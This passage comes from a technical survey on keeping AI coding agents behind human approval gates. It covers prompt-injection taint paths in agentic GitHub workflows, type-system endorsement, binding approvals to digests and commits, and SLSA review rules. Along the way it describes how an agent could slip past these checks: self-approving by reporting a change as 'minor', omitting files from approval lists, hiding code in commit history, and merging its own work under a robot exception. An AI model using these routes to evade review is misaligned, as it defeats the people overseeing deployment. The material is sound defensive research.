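3. If taint reaches the prompt of an agent that can act, TaintAWI reports a path.
4. If taint reaches the prompt of any AI step, that step's outputs become tainted.
5. If a tainted output reaches a command that changes something, TaintAWI reports a path.

Finally, it drops paths that an effective guard blocks. An instruction to ignore suspicious text does not count as a guard, because the same model interprets both the instruction and the text. Such instructions are also uncommon. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) found text about untrusted instructions, or about which sources may direct the agent, in 9.4% of 288 workflow files.

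TaintAWI found one path in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A workflow put the title and text of each new issue into a prompt and asked the agent to choose labels. One job passed the agent's answer as its output to another, where a short script applied the labels. The issue text reached the script only through the model, so a tracker without the fourth rule would lose track of it there.

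Wang and colleagues analyzed 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories in just over 12 minutes. TaintAWI flagged 519. The researchers checked each report by hand and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496, 343 were previously unknown. By the time of publication, maintainers had responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24.

The number of missed paths is harder to estimate because nobody knows all the paths that exist. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 real problems, which TaintAWI had missed mostly because of incomplete lists and complicated scripts. This sample does not give an overall miss rate.

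The main route was through agents' outputs, which a later script used in 419 of the 496 cases. With the fourth rule switched off, TaintAWI found only 103 cases. About half of the paths had more than five nodes, so a reviewer who reads one step at a time could easily miss them.

ARGUS, the forerunner of this work, is a static taint analyzer that Muralee and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find code injection in ordinary workflows. Wang and colleagues specified which inputs were agent prompts and ran ARGUS on the same files. It raised 831 alerts and covered 66 of the 496 cases, because it stops tracking taint at the prompt. The comparison favors TaintAWI, since all 496 cases come from TaintAWI's reports.

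### Adapting the analysis to an approval gate

Many of the 496 cases end in a label or comment on an issue, which may never affect a running system, so the total is not a count of unreviewed paths to production. TaintAWI also excludes workflows in which only maintainers can start the agent. These matter just as much for the bookshop, because a list of permitted users controls who can give the agent a task, not whether anyone reviews the result.

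To check the approval gate, an engineer would mark every agent output as tainted, whatever the agent's prompt contained. The sinks would be the steps that change production, and the only effective guard would be a person's approval of the change itself. The graph would also need arrows for saved build files and stored artifacts, since Wang and colleagues left attacks through these out of scope.

As stated, TaintAWI's five rules spread taint only along data arrows, so they miss implicit flows. Suppose a workflow deploys the main branch whenever the agent's test summary reads "ready". The deploy command is fixed and contains nothing the agent wrote, so the rules would not taint it, even though the agent decides whether and when it runs. A program-counter label would taint the command because it would mark every step that depends on the summary as low.

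### How far to trust a clean scan

Developers more often use workflow scanners, which mostly look for known risky patterns. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. It excluded ARGUS because the tool's last update was more than two years old.

The scanners' results differed widely, even for the same kind of weakness. For injection, where untrusted input can end up in a command, scorecard reported 5 cases, poutine 107, semgrep 255 and zizmor 1,778. This is partly because zizmor flags many expressions that might be dangerous, while poutine looks for a few specific combinations.

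To check the tools' findings, Fares and colleagues labeled 54 workflows by hand. Across the seven kinds of weakness that both tools cover, 23% of zizmor's findings were correct, and it found 59% of the real weaknesses. For poutine, the figures were 57% and 11%. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 71 weaknesses of those kinds, 14 of them injections. A scan can find a path around the gate, but both tools, especially poutine, miss far too many weaknesses for a clean result to show that there is none.

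### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub applies integrity labels at the other end, before its agents read anything. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
| --- | --- |
| Merged | Merged changes and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
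| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow sets a minimum level, and the filter removes everything below it. An agent may not read below its minimum or write above its own level. These rules resemble Biba's strict integrity, with sets of tags as labels. Maintainers can raise a single issue or comment to "approved" by adding a chosen label or an emoji reaction, and a negative reaction from a maintainer overrides a positive one. A separate mechanism, safe outputs, limits what the agent can send out.

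The levels depend mostly on who wrote something and whether it was merged. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as approved. The filter's built-in list of trusted bots also includes Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant, so Copilot's comments count as approved before anyone has read them. In a private repository like the bookshop's, everything else an agent posts also counts as approved. A second agent that reads only approved content would still read the first agent's unreviewed suggestions, and the shop could not use the "approved" level as evidence that a person had approved anything.

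## Human approval as endorsement in a type system

A high-integrity label is evidence of a person's approval only if nothing else can produce it. A security type system can guarantee this within a program. It gives every variable an integrity label alongside its ordinary type, such as text or number, and the compiler checks the labels before the program runs. In the bookshop's release program, the `deploy` function accepts only high-integrity values, and an operation called `endorse` is the only way to turn a low-integrity value into a high-integrity one. The agent's code is not allowed to call `endorse`.

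### A typing rule for approval

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give a typing rule for this operation. Write i(v) for the integrity label of v, and pc for the program-counter label. The line `v = endorse(e)` passes the check if three conditions hold:

- The value e has a low label, and the endorsement raises it to a high one.
- i(v) ≤ pc.
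- The endorsement leaves the secrecy of e unchanged.

Because `deploy` needs a high value, the second condition means that pc must be high wherever the program endorses something for deployment. In other words, nothing the agent wrote may decide whether that line runs. The following program passes:

```
1  change = read(agent_branch)
2  decision = read(review_console)
3  if decision == "approve":
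4      release = endorse(change)
5      deploy(release)
```

| Line | Result of the check | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `change` is low | The agent can write to its branch |
| 2 | `decision` is high | Only the reviewer can write to the console |
| 3 | pc stays high | The condition tests a high value |
| 4 | `release` is high | pc is high, so `endorse` may raise the label |
| 5 | Accepted | `deploy` receives a high value, and pc is high |

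If the programmer skipped line 4 and wrote `deploy(change)`, the compiler would reject the program. The reviewer reads the agent's change before deciding, so the agent has some influence on the decision. Line 2 relies on the shop's choice to give the console a high label, which means trusting the reviewer's judgment despite that influence.

Now suppose the shop wants to spare its reviewer the trivial changes and lets the agent rate the risk of each one:

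```
1  change = read(agent_branch)
2  risk = read(agent_report)
3  if risk == "minor":
4      release = endorse(change)
5      deploy(release)
```

The agent wrote the report, so `risk` has a low label, and pc is low on lines 4 and 5. If `release` has a high label, line 4 breaks the second condition. If the programmer gives `release` a low label instead, line 4 passes but `deploy` rejects the value. Without these checks, the agent could approve its own work by writing "minor".

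LLMbda, the agent language from the previous section, treats this case differently because it tracks labels while the program runs. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the program reaches an `endorse` by branching on an untrusted condition. The `endorse` runs, but its result stays untrusted.

The rule also limits what can start a release. If the agent's request for review triggers the release program, the whole program runs with a low pc, so no `endorse` in it can produce a high value. The shop can avoid this by starting the program on the reviewer's decision or on a fixed schedule.

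### What remains of noninterference

Plain noninterference would keep even an approved fix by the agent out of production, as the section on noninterference explained. Any program with a useful `endorse` therefore violates plain noninterference.

A theorem in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) recovers part of the property. If a well-typed program runs twice with different untrusted inputs, either its trusted results are the same or at least one run endorsed some untrusted data. Untrusted inputs therefore cannot change trusted results without an endorsement, but once either run contains one, the theorem places no limit on how the results differ.

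Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, define a more useful condition for an approval gate, integrity robustness. It concerns trusted events, which are assignments to trusted variables or the end of the program. The definition starts from one run and considers all the alternative actions by the agent that would have led to the same trusted events so far and then to another. These alternatives must all produce the same next trusted event, except those in which an endorsement received a different value.

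For the bookshop, this means that once the endorsed changes are settled, nothing else the agent does can alter what production does next. The HyperLTL formula in the section on model checking expresses a similar property by comparing runs with the same approvals, and a model checker has to search the states to establish it. Askarov and Myers state that their type checker enforces integrity robustness, but their proof is for the corresponding condition on secrets. Their definition also doesn't cover an agent that only stops the program from making progress, so the agent could still delay an approved fix.

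### Robust declassification and qualified robustness

Researchers first studied such conditions to protect secrets. Declassification, the secrecy counterpart of endorsement, makes secret data public. It is robust if an attacker cannot affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything.

Let c[a] be a program c with the attacker's code a inserted. Robust declassification requires that, for any two starting memories M₁ and M₂ and any two attacks a and a′, if running c[a] from M₁ and from M₂ looks the same to the attacker, then so does running c[a′] from each. An attacker therefore learns no more by interfering than by only watching.

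In one of Askarov and Myers's examples, a service releases confidential data if the time of a request is later than an embargo. The declassification is not robust because the requester supplies the time and can get the data early by claiming a later time.

Robustness can also rule out programs that work as intended. Myers and colleagues describe a seller who lets customers choose which of two confidential items to buy. The customer's choice determines what the program releases, which violates robust declassification, but the seller doesn't mind as long as the customer pays. The program can mark the choice with `endorse`. Qualified robustness keeps the same requirement but treats every endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so each starting memory leads to a set of possible runs, and the definition compares these sets.

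This interpretation of `endorse` suits the seller better than the bookshop. Myers and colleagues intend it for values that an attacker is allowed to influence because the security policy does not depend on them, whereas the bookshop's policy depends entirely on which change the reviewer endorses.

Askarov and Myers also criticize the earlier definitions because a program that never ends satisfies them whatever it releases. This matters for a deployment service, which is supposed to run indefinitely. They add that a property of sets of possible runs can stop holding when an engineer replaces an arbitrary choice with a particular implementation.

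### Cheating in a sealed-bid auction

Cecchetti and colleagues show that robust declassification can also miss a fault in an endorsement. In their example, Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Alice bids €100. The auctioneer endorses her bid, so that she can no longer change it, and broadcasts it in a form that nobody can open until both bidders agree.

Some encryption is malleable, which would let Bob turn an encrypted bid of €100 into an encrypted bid of €101 without learning either number. He submits the result, the auctioneer endorses it and opens both bids, and Bob wins by €1. Robust declassification permits this because both bids have high integrity by the time the auctioneer reveals them.

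The auctioneer was wrong to endorse Bob's bid as Bob's own choice, because it contained information that Bob could not read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore propose transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it.

Their typing rule for `endorse` still requires a high pc and adds a condition that links integrity to secrecy. The more authority it takes to release a piece of data, the more integrity the data must have before anyone can endorse it. The label on Bob's bid requires both bidders to agree to its release, so the bid would need the integrity of both. It has only Bob's, so the compiler rejects the endorsement.

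The auction becomes secure if Alice's bid is secret to Alice alone and Bob's to Bob alone. The rule then allows the endorsement of Bob's bid, and the ordinary flow rules prevent him from putting Alice's number into it. The stricter secrecy label in the first version had made the auction less secure. Cecchetti and colleagues built the rule into a Haskell library, and the compiler rejected the first version of the auction and accepted the second.

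A similar fault could occur at the bookshop. Suppose the agent may not read the token for the hosting company but can write a placeholder for it in a settings file, and the build service later replaces the placeholder with the real token. The shop's endorsement is transparent if it endorses the file before the replacement, but not after, because the file then contains content that the agent could not read.

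### Why the definition compares four runs

Noninterference compares two runs, but exposing Bob requires more than two. The table shows which bid the auctioneer endorses for him, depending on his strategy and Alice's secret bid.

| | Bob submits 101 | Bob submits Alice's bid plus 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice bids 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Alice bids 200 | 101 | **201** |

In the bottom row, Bob's strategy changes the endorsed value, which endorsement is meant to allow. In the right-hand column, a trusted value depends on a secret, which is also allowed in general, since Alice's own bid is both trusted and secret. The fault appears only when we compare the rows. Bob's two strategies have the same effect when Alice bids 100 and different effects when she bids 200, so her secret determines whether his choice affects the endorsed value.

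Transparent endorsement forbids this pattern. If two attacks produce the same trusted results with one secret, they must also do so with any other secret. The full definition excludes some uninteresting secrets, such as a choice between two secret options that are identical. Robust declassification reverses the roles of attacks and secrets. If two secrets look the same under one attack, they must look the same under any other attack.

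A model checker that tested such a condition by running copies of the model side by side would need four copies. For the bookshop model, which has 21 reachable states, this could mean 194,481 combinations of states, compared with 441 for two copies. A type checker avoids this search because it examines each line of the program once.

Cecchetti and colleagues can guarantee robust declassification only for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify. The auction does both, so they define nonmalleable information flow, which applies the same comparisons only while the values already endorsed or declassified agree between the relevant runs. An earlier approval may then influence later ones, but unendorsed data may not control what the program reveals, and unreleased secrets may not control what it endorses. Every program that passes their type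 checker has this property.

### What the supplier could read and what the reviewer saw

The condition for transparent endorsement concerns only the supplier, although the name could suggest that the reviewer had a clear view of the change. At the bookshop, the supplier is the agent, which can read nearly everything it writes, so almost any ordinary code change meets the condition.

Suppose the agent submits 3,000 changed lines with a security hole on line 2,000, and the reviewer approves the change without opening it. The endorsement is transparent because the agent could read all 3,000 lines, and it would still be transparent if the reviewer read every line and misunderstood line 2,000. TO-security, described in the section on noninterference, comes closer to a condition on the reviewer because an intermediary can pass on only what it has observed, but it doesn't require the reviewer to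 understand the change either.

### Replacing the agent with a weaker one

The 2017 definitions are hard to apply, partly because they refer to `endorse` statements inside the program as well as to its visible behavior. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, restate them using a method from cryptography. A program is secure if, for every real attacker, there is a more limited "ideal" attacker who would cause the same trusted outputs and leak the same information. The extra powers of the real attacker then make no difference. Each property corresponds to a different limit on the ideal attacker:

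| Property | May the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | May it read public data as the program runs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself | Yes |

In the auction, the real Bob computes his bid from Alice's, which he cannot read. An ideal Bob has to name a number, so he could not always bid exactly €1 more than Alice. The insecure auction therefore fails the test for nonmalleable information flow.

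Some programs violate the 2017 definition but satisfy the new one. For example, if the auctioneer endorses both bids but then always announces the same result, Bob gains nothing by cheating. The program still violates the 2017 definition because that definition's record of the run includes the endorsements. It satisfies the new definition because nobody could distinguish it from a program that ignores the bids. The new definition also needs no special exclusion for uninteresting inputs.

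The main theorem is especially useful for an approval gate. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, for any program that passes their type checker, the ideal attacker needs to act only at `endorse` statements, where it may choose the value about to be endorsed, and at `declassify` statements, where it may read the result. An engineer who checks the bookshop's release program can therefore replace the real agent, which may alter any untrusted variable at any step, with one that only chooses what to submit for endorsement. The engineer then has to examine only the program's `endorse` statements.

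The Rocq proof assistant checked all the proofs, which take about 5,000 lines. The theorem does not rule out an attacker influencing whether the program finishes. It also assumes that the attacker's powers and the trust between parties stay fixed throughout the run, so it does not cover an agent that takes over the reviewer's account halfway through.

### Endorsing data instead of approving each action

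Endorsement can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES, a system that hides untrusted data from the model in variables. When PRUDENTIA needs to read a variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the data becomes trusted and the agent can continue without lowering its label.

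Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require a sensitive tool call. An agent that reads the email without endorsement becomes untrusted and needs ten approvals. With PRUDENTIA, the user endorses the email once, and the agent then carries out all ten tasks. The agent also has access to the list of calls that the security policy restricts, so it can skip the endorsement request if it predicts that it will make no restricted calls after reading the data.

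Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo. For each agent, they counted how often a person would have had to step in on the tasks it completed, and measured the share of all tasks it completed without intervention. The basic agent in the table asks for approval before every sensitive call. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Model | Interventions: basic agent | Interventions: FIDES | Interventions: PRUDENTIA | Completed alone: FIDES | Completed alone: PRUDENTIA |
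| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without intervention, so the design seems to depend on a model that can plan around the policy. The intervention count favors agents that fail at difficult tasks, because it excludes tasks the agent did not complete. With GPT-4o and unlimited interventions, PRUDENTIA completed 61.4% of the tasks and FIDES completed 56.3%.

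The benefit of endorsement alone is harder to judge. Kolluri and colleagues credit it with much of the improvement on tasks that depend on untrusted data, where PRUDENTIA needed up to 2.5 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But that difference also reflects PRUDENTIA's access to the policy and its planning step. They assumed that a person would approve every request on a successful task, so the experiment counted approval requests without testing how well people would decide them.

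An endorsement also covers more than an approval does. The user who endorses the email has not seen the ten calls that follow, and the agent may misread an item on the list. PRUDENTIA's design accepts this risk because it aims to stop attacks hidden in data and assumes that the model planning the work can be trusted. At the bookshop, an employee could endorse a carrier's price list, and the agent could still write €32.00 instead of €3.20 in the rates table. The approval gate would require someone to endorse the rates the agent wrote.

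### When the review is poor

The main objection to treating approval as endorsement is that `endorse` raises the label no matter how poor the review was. The passing program at the start of this section would type-check even if the reviewer spent only a second on the change. The type system cannot measure how well people review, which a later section covers, but it can limit what a careless approval lets through.

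One approach is to endorse only narrow types of data. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that endorses some values without asking a person. A separate model extracts values from untrusted text and may return only those whose type is on a fixed list, such as web addresses, email addresses and dates. The system refuses free text, which could contain instructions. The bookshop could similarly accept a delivery rate only if it is a number between €1 and €10. A careless reviewer could no longer approve €32.00, but could still approve €3.90 instead of €3.20. This approach also helps little with code, because a type loose enough for useful programs also allows harmful ones.

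An endorsement can also be limited to one tool, as in *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' stored memory. Once a user confirms a value for one tool, that tool may reuse it without further confirmation for as long as the system keeps its copy, but another tool needs a new confirmation. Confirming each value does not establish that later combinations are safe. A bookshop employee might confirm a low delivery charge and a generous discount separately, without noticing that together they make the shop lose money on every order.

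The shop can also set conditions that an approval must meet. Askarov and Myers define a checked endorsement, written `endorse(x) if e then c1 else c2`. The program treats x as trusted only in c1, which runs only if the condition e is true. The type checker lets e depend on x, since the purpose of e is to examine x, but everything else in e must already be trusted.

If the condition is that the change passes its tests, the type checker accepts the program when the shop's engineers wrote the tests but rejects it when the agent did, because the agent could write tests that any change would pass. The shop could also require that the reviewer belongs to the team responsible for the code and has opened every changed file, though a reviewer can meet both conditions without reading carefully.

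The last option is to require two endorsers. Labels can name the parties who vouch for a value, as {web, payments} did in the first section. Cecchetti and colleagues write the combination of two parties as A ∧ B. If `deploy` requires both names and each team's `endorse` can add only its own, a program that collects only one approval will not compile. Two reviewers who each independently missed one bad change in ten would both miss one in a hundred, but their mistakes are unlikely to be independent because both may rely on the same misleading description from the agent. The label also records two accounts, so one person who controls both could give both approvals.

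## Binding an approval to exactly what is deployed

In the release program from the previous section, `deploy` receives the same value that `endorse` returned. The bookshop's real pipeline doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer approves lines on a screen, and minutes or weeks later a deployer installs a file that a build service made from them. If someone replaces the lines or the file in between, the shop runs something the reviewer didn't approve.

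Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It appeared in the bookshop model, when the agent wrote y after the deployer had checked x. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes longer gaps in current tools. Some deployment jobs wait for a reviewer and then fetch a branch by name, so they get whatever the branch contains by then. An allow rule, which lets a coding agent repeat a command without new approval, can stay in force for weeks while the files behind the command change. The code editor Cursor used to require approval for a tool server's configuration only once, then accept later changes without it.

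The usual remedy is to record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's content. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so an approval that includes the digest applies to only one version of the file. The commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* ties decisions to artifacts this way. The version control system Git also uses a digest to identify each commit, a snapshot of all the files in a repository, whereas a branch name can point to a new commit every hour.

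Digests fix content, but at every step between the reviewer and production the shop still has to trust something:

| Step | What a digest can fix | What the shop still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer approves a commit | Every file in the commit | The review tool displays the change in full |
| Build service fetches the commit | The source code it should use | It uses that code and no unapproved inputs |
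| Build service makes the artifact | The finished file | The compiler and other build tools add nothing |
| Deployer installs the artifact | The file it should install | It checks the digest and installs the file it checked |
| Program runs | Nothing that it reads later | Whoever can change its settings and data |

### Files behind the approved file

A digest protects only the files it covers. Suppose the bookshop approves `deploy.yml`, a file whose only command runs a deployment script. The script loads every file in a folder called `permissions` and gives the new program the permissions listed there. Editing the script or the folder changes what the deployment does but not the digest of `deploy.yml`.

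Hossen defines the authority set A(R, t) as the files in repository state R that the configuration of task t leads it to read. It includes the approved file, e, and every file that e leads to. An approval is sound if it binds the whole authority set. If a tool loads an entire folder, the approval must also bind the list of files in the folder, so that adding a file counts as a change. An approval is exact if it is sound and binds nothing else. Hossen compares four kinds of binding:

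- A single-file binding stores the path and digest of e. It is sound only if A(R, t) = {e}.
- A file-set binding stores a set S of files and folders with one digest for all of them. To compute it, the checker sorts the paths, puts each file's digest next to its path, and takes the digest of the resulting list. The binding is sound if S covers all of A(R, t) and exact if it covers nothing more.
- A manifest binding stores the digest of a manifest, a file that lists other files with their digests. The checker verifies the manifest first and then each file on the list. It is as sound and exact as that list.
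- A commit binding stores a commit identifier, and the task runs from that snapshot. It is sound for every task but exact only if the task reads the whole repository.

For the bookshop, the bindings differ in which later edits require a new approval:

| Binding | Edit to `deploy.yml` | Edit to the script | New file in `permissions` | Edit to an unrelated file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single file | Yes | **No** | **No** | No |
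| File set or manifest covering all three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hossen recommends binding an approval to a commit wherever a task can run from a fixed snapshot. This method cannot support a standing approval, such as an allow rule, because the next commit ends the approval.

To measure how often a single-file binding misses a change, Hossen studied 20 public repositories in which the approved file leads to others. He audited each authority set by hand. The sets had 2 to 44 files, with a median of five. He then examined up to 500 past commits per repository, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. A check of the approved file's digest would have missed all 296, which were ordinary development work with no attacker involved.

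The exact share is uncertain. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. The share was 1 in 24 where a program generates the workflow files, but 145 in 184 for files that determine what a release deploys. Hossen chose repositories that split their instructions across files, so the figures do not describe repositories in general. He also counted every change to a file's content, including harmless ones. Binding approval to the full set of files would have required a new approval on about one commit in ten, compared with one in 21 for the approved file alone.

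Hossen also demonstrated the effects of such edits on local copies of two repositories. In one, the approved workflow runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. Adding a few lines to one of those files gave a deployed role write access to a storage bucket that it could previously only read. In the other, the approved file is a policy module, but its decision thresholds are in a separate settings file. After Hossen changed one line there from `min_human_approvals: 1` to `min_human_approvals: 0`, the repository's own software required no human approval for high-risk changes. The single-file check accepted both edits, and the file-set check rejected both.

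### Letting the agent list the files

Someone has to supply the file set. Coding agents already describe the actions that users approve, so in June 2026 Hossen tested whether two of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also supply the file set. Each agent attempted four tasks eight times each: a Terraform deployment, a software installation, a policy decision and a control task that reads only one file. Hossen excluded two runs in which the agent had read an earlier reference list, leaving 62.

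The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 runs, but they often included different files. For the Terraform deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets. Codex named the 43 audited files every time. Claude Code named four different sets in eight runs, and two of them contained none of the 42 Terraform files. Those two records had the right format and a correct digest, so a checker that relied on them would accept any later change to the cloud configuration.

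Across all tasks, 59 of the 62 records covered every audited file, but only 24 were exact. Most of the others included whole folders. If the installation task's entire folder counts as its authority set, the number of exact records rises to 40.

The agents were also poor at recognizing when they needed a file set. In a separate test, Hossen gave them a record with room for one file and let them declare it insufficient. They did so in 44 of 48 runs on tasks that read several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that reads only one.

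Four tasks are a small sample, and newer models may be more consistent. But even a consistent agent could leave out a file deliberately, so a gate that treats the agent as untrusted cannot rely on its list. Hossen recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and use the agent's list only as a proposal. The gate can check that list against the deployment tool's record of its inputs, a reviewed manifest, or a rule that includes whole folders. A folder rule can also miss files, because in two of the three tasks that read several files, one audited file was outside the folders that held the rest.

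### From the reviewer's screen to the commit

The bookshop can deploy from a fixed snapshot, so it can approve commits and avoid listing files. It then needs evidence that people approved the exact commit it builds. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a set of levels for source code. At the highest, Level 4, the requirements in SLSA's *Source* include four rules on review:

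- Two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch before it takes effect. Either one submits the change and another reviews it, or two people review it.
- The approval must cover the final revision. If anyone changes the code during the review, people must review the new version too.
- An approval applies only in its own context, such as one branch of one repository. Moving reviewed code elsewhere requires another review.
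- The review tool must clearly present the result of accepting the change.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. If the agent submits the rounding fix from its own account, two people therefore have to review it. If an engineer submits the agent's work as her own, only one other person has to review it, and the rule includes no check that the engineer has read the code.

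Some projects may not have enough people for two-party review. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines problems that developers reported on GitHub between 2021 and 2023, and lists two-party review among the requirements with limited feasibility.

The rule on final revisions stops the agent from changing code after the reviewer has approved it, but the agent can also hide code in a branch's history. SLSA describes an attack in which commit X adds malicious code and commit Y removes it. The reviewer sees only the combined change, which contains none of the malicious lines. An ordinary merge would make X part of the main branch's history. If the bookshop's deployer accepts any commit in that history, the agent can ask it to deploy X. The shop can prevent this by squashing each approved change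 into a single new commit when it merges, so that X never enters the main branch.

Large companies may also merge changes in batches, called merge trains. Reviewers approve each change separately, and the repository later combines them into a commit that nobody has reviewed as a whole. SLSA allows this if the repository platform attests that the commit contains the approved changes, applied in order, and nothing else. The platform then becomes part of the trusted base. Even with this attestation, two changes that are safe separately may be harmful together.

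### The exception for trusted robots

Level 4 also lets an organization grant a trusted robot a "perpetual exception" to a policy. SLSA's example is a bot that may merge a change without two-person review. Such bots include Dependabot, which updates a project's outside libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and its identity and code must be protected from influence by any one person.

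An AI agent's output depends partly on the text it reads, and one outsider can influence that text by posting an issue. The definition does not mention this kind of influence. A company could therefore give its agent the exception, on the grounds that several people control the agent's account and program, and claim Level 4 while the agent merges its own work without approval.

The advice in SLSA's list of threats is stricter than SLSA's requirements. The list recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write, and it advises organizations to remove exceptions. One of its examples is a rule that lets documentation skip review, which an attacker exploits by naming a malicious program `help.md`. The automatic rule for documentation in *Guarded Commits* is a similar exception.

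The attestations may not show whether a robot used an exception. A source summary, the signed statement that a repository platform issues about a commit, has a source-level field that allows only Levels 0 to 3. A separate property, `SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED`, indicates that two trusted persons reviewed the code. A platform may issue this property only under the two-party review rules, but those include the robot exception, so it might also issue the property for a robot's unreviewed change. SLSA permits the bookshop to define its own property, which can avoid the ambiguity by meaning that two people reviewed the change and no exception applied.

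### From the commit to the artifact

After people approve a commit, the build service turns it into an artifact with a different digest, so the shop needs evidence linking the artifact to the commit. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of who made an artifact, how, and from what. SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Each in-toto statement identifies its subject by digest and contains claims about it. For the rounding fix, the subject is the new artifact, and the claims identify the build service, the repository and the approved commit.

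The value of this evidence depends on who could have forged it. At SLSA's Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be unsigned, so forging it is trivial. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another and that a build's commands cannot reach the signing key. The bookshop needs Level 3 because its build service runs tests that the agent wrote. At a lower level, one of those tests might read the key and sign false provenance for any file.

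Level 3 also covers the saved files that an earlier build of unreviewed code left behind, as described in the section on taint tracking. In SLSA's example, an attacker compiles a login file with an option that makes every authorization check succeed. If the build service labels saved files only by the digest of their source, the next build reuses the compromised version. To prevent this, the label must cover every input, including the compiler and its options, and ordinary builds must not be able to write to the store of saved files unless each file has its own Level 3 provenance.

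Provenance may not list all the outside libraries in a build, and an artifact's level does not indicate the levels of its libraries. If the approved commit names a library without a digest, the build service may download different code under the same name. A lockfile, which is a manifest binding in Hossen's sense, prevents this by listing the exact digest of each library.

### Rebuilding the artifact or proving the compilation

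Signed provenance is only reliable if the build service is trustworthy. The shop can check the service's work with a reproducible build, in which the same inputs always produce an identical file. A second service builds the approved commit, and if the digests match, a fault in the first service alone did not change the file. The two services must be independent, because one attack can compromise both if they run the same vulnerable software. Differences between compilers or build environments can also change the output without any tampering.

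Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, propose a way to check a compilation without repeating it. They run the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every instruction, encodes the run as a system of equations and uses them to generate a cryptographic proof that the compiler ran correctly. The proof binds the digest of the source code, the identity of the compiler and the compiled output. Anyone with these items can check the proof, which is reliable if the cryptography is sound and the virtual machine has no relevant faults.

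Ron and Monperrus produced valid proofs for 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two widely used cryptography libraries. When they substituted another compiler, altered the source or output, or reused a proof for a different file, the proof failed the check every time. Typical files took about 80 seconds to compile with a proof and about 49 seconds to check, while ordinary compilation took less than a hundredth of a second. Anyone who has the compiler can therefore rebuild the output for these small files far faster than they can check the proof. Checking time barely grew with file size, so the method may be more useful for larger programs. The prototype uses a small teaching compiler and stops at assembly code, so it does not cover the steps that turn this code into a program a server can run.

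CompCert is a compiler whose developers proved mathematically that it translates programs correctly. That proof does not establish that a particular artifact came from a particular source. Ron and Monperrus's proof of compilation does, but it does not show that the compiler is correct.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" why an honest record of a build may not be enough. An attacker proceeds as follows:

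1. Modify a compiler's source code so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Make it also add both modifications whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. Compile this version, install the result, and restore the original source code.

From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler is clean, but the installed compiler still adds the back door. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts the modifications back.

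None of the techniques above detects this by itself. The provenance is accurate, since the build service did use the approved source. Two services with the same compiler produce identical artifacts, both with the back door. The proof of compilation is also valid, because the agreed-on compiler did run. Verifying the compiler's provenance only moves the problem to the compiler that built it. SLSA's *Build* guidance acknowledges that this chain has to stop at tools without provenance.

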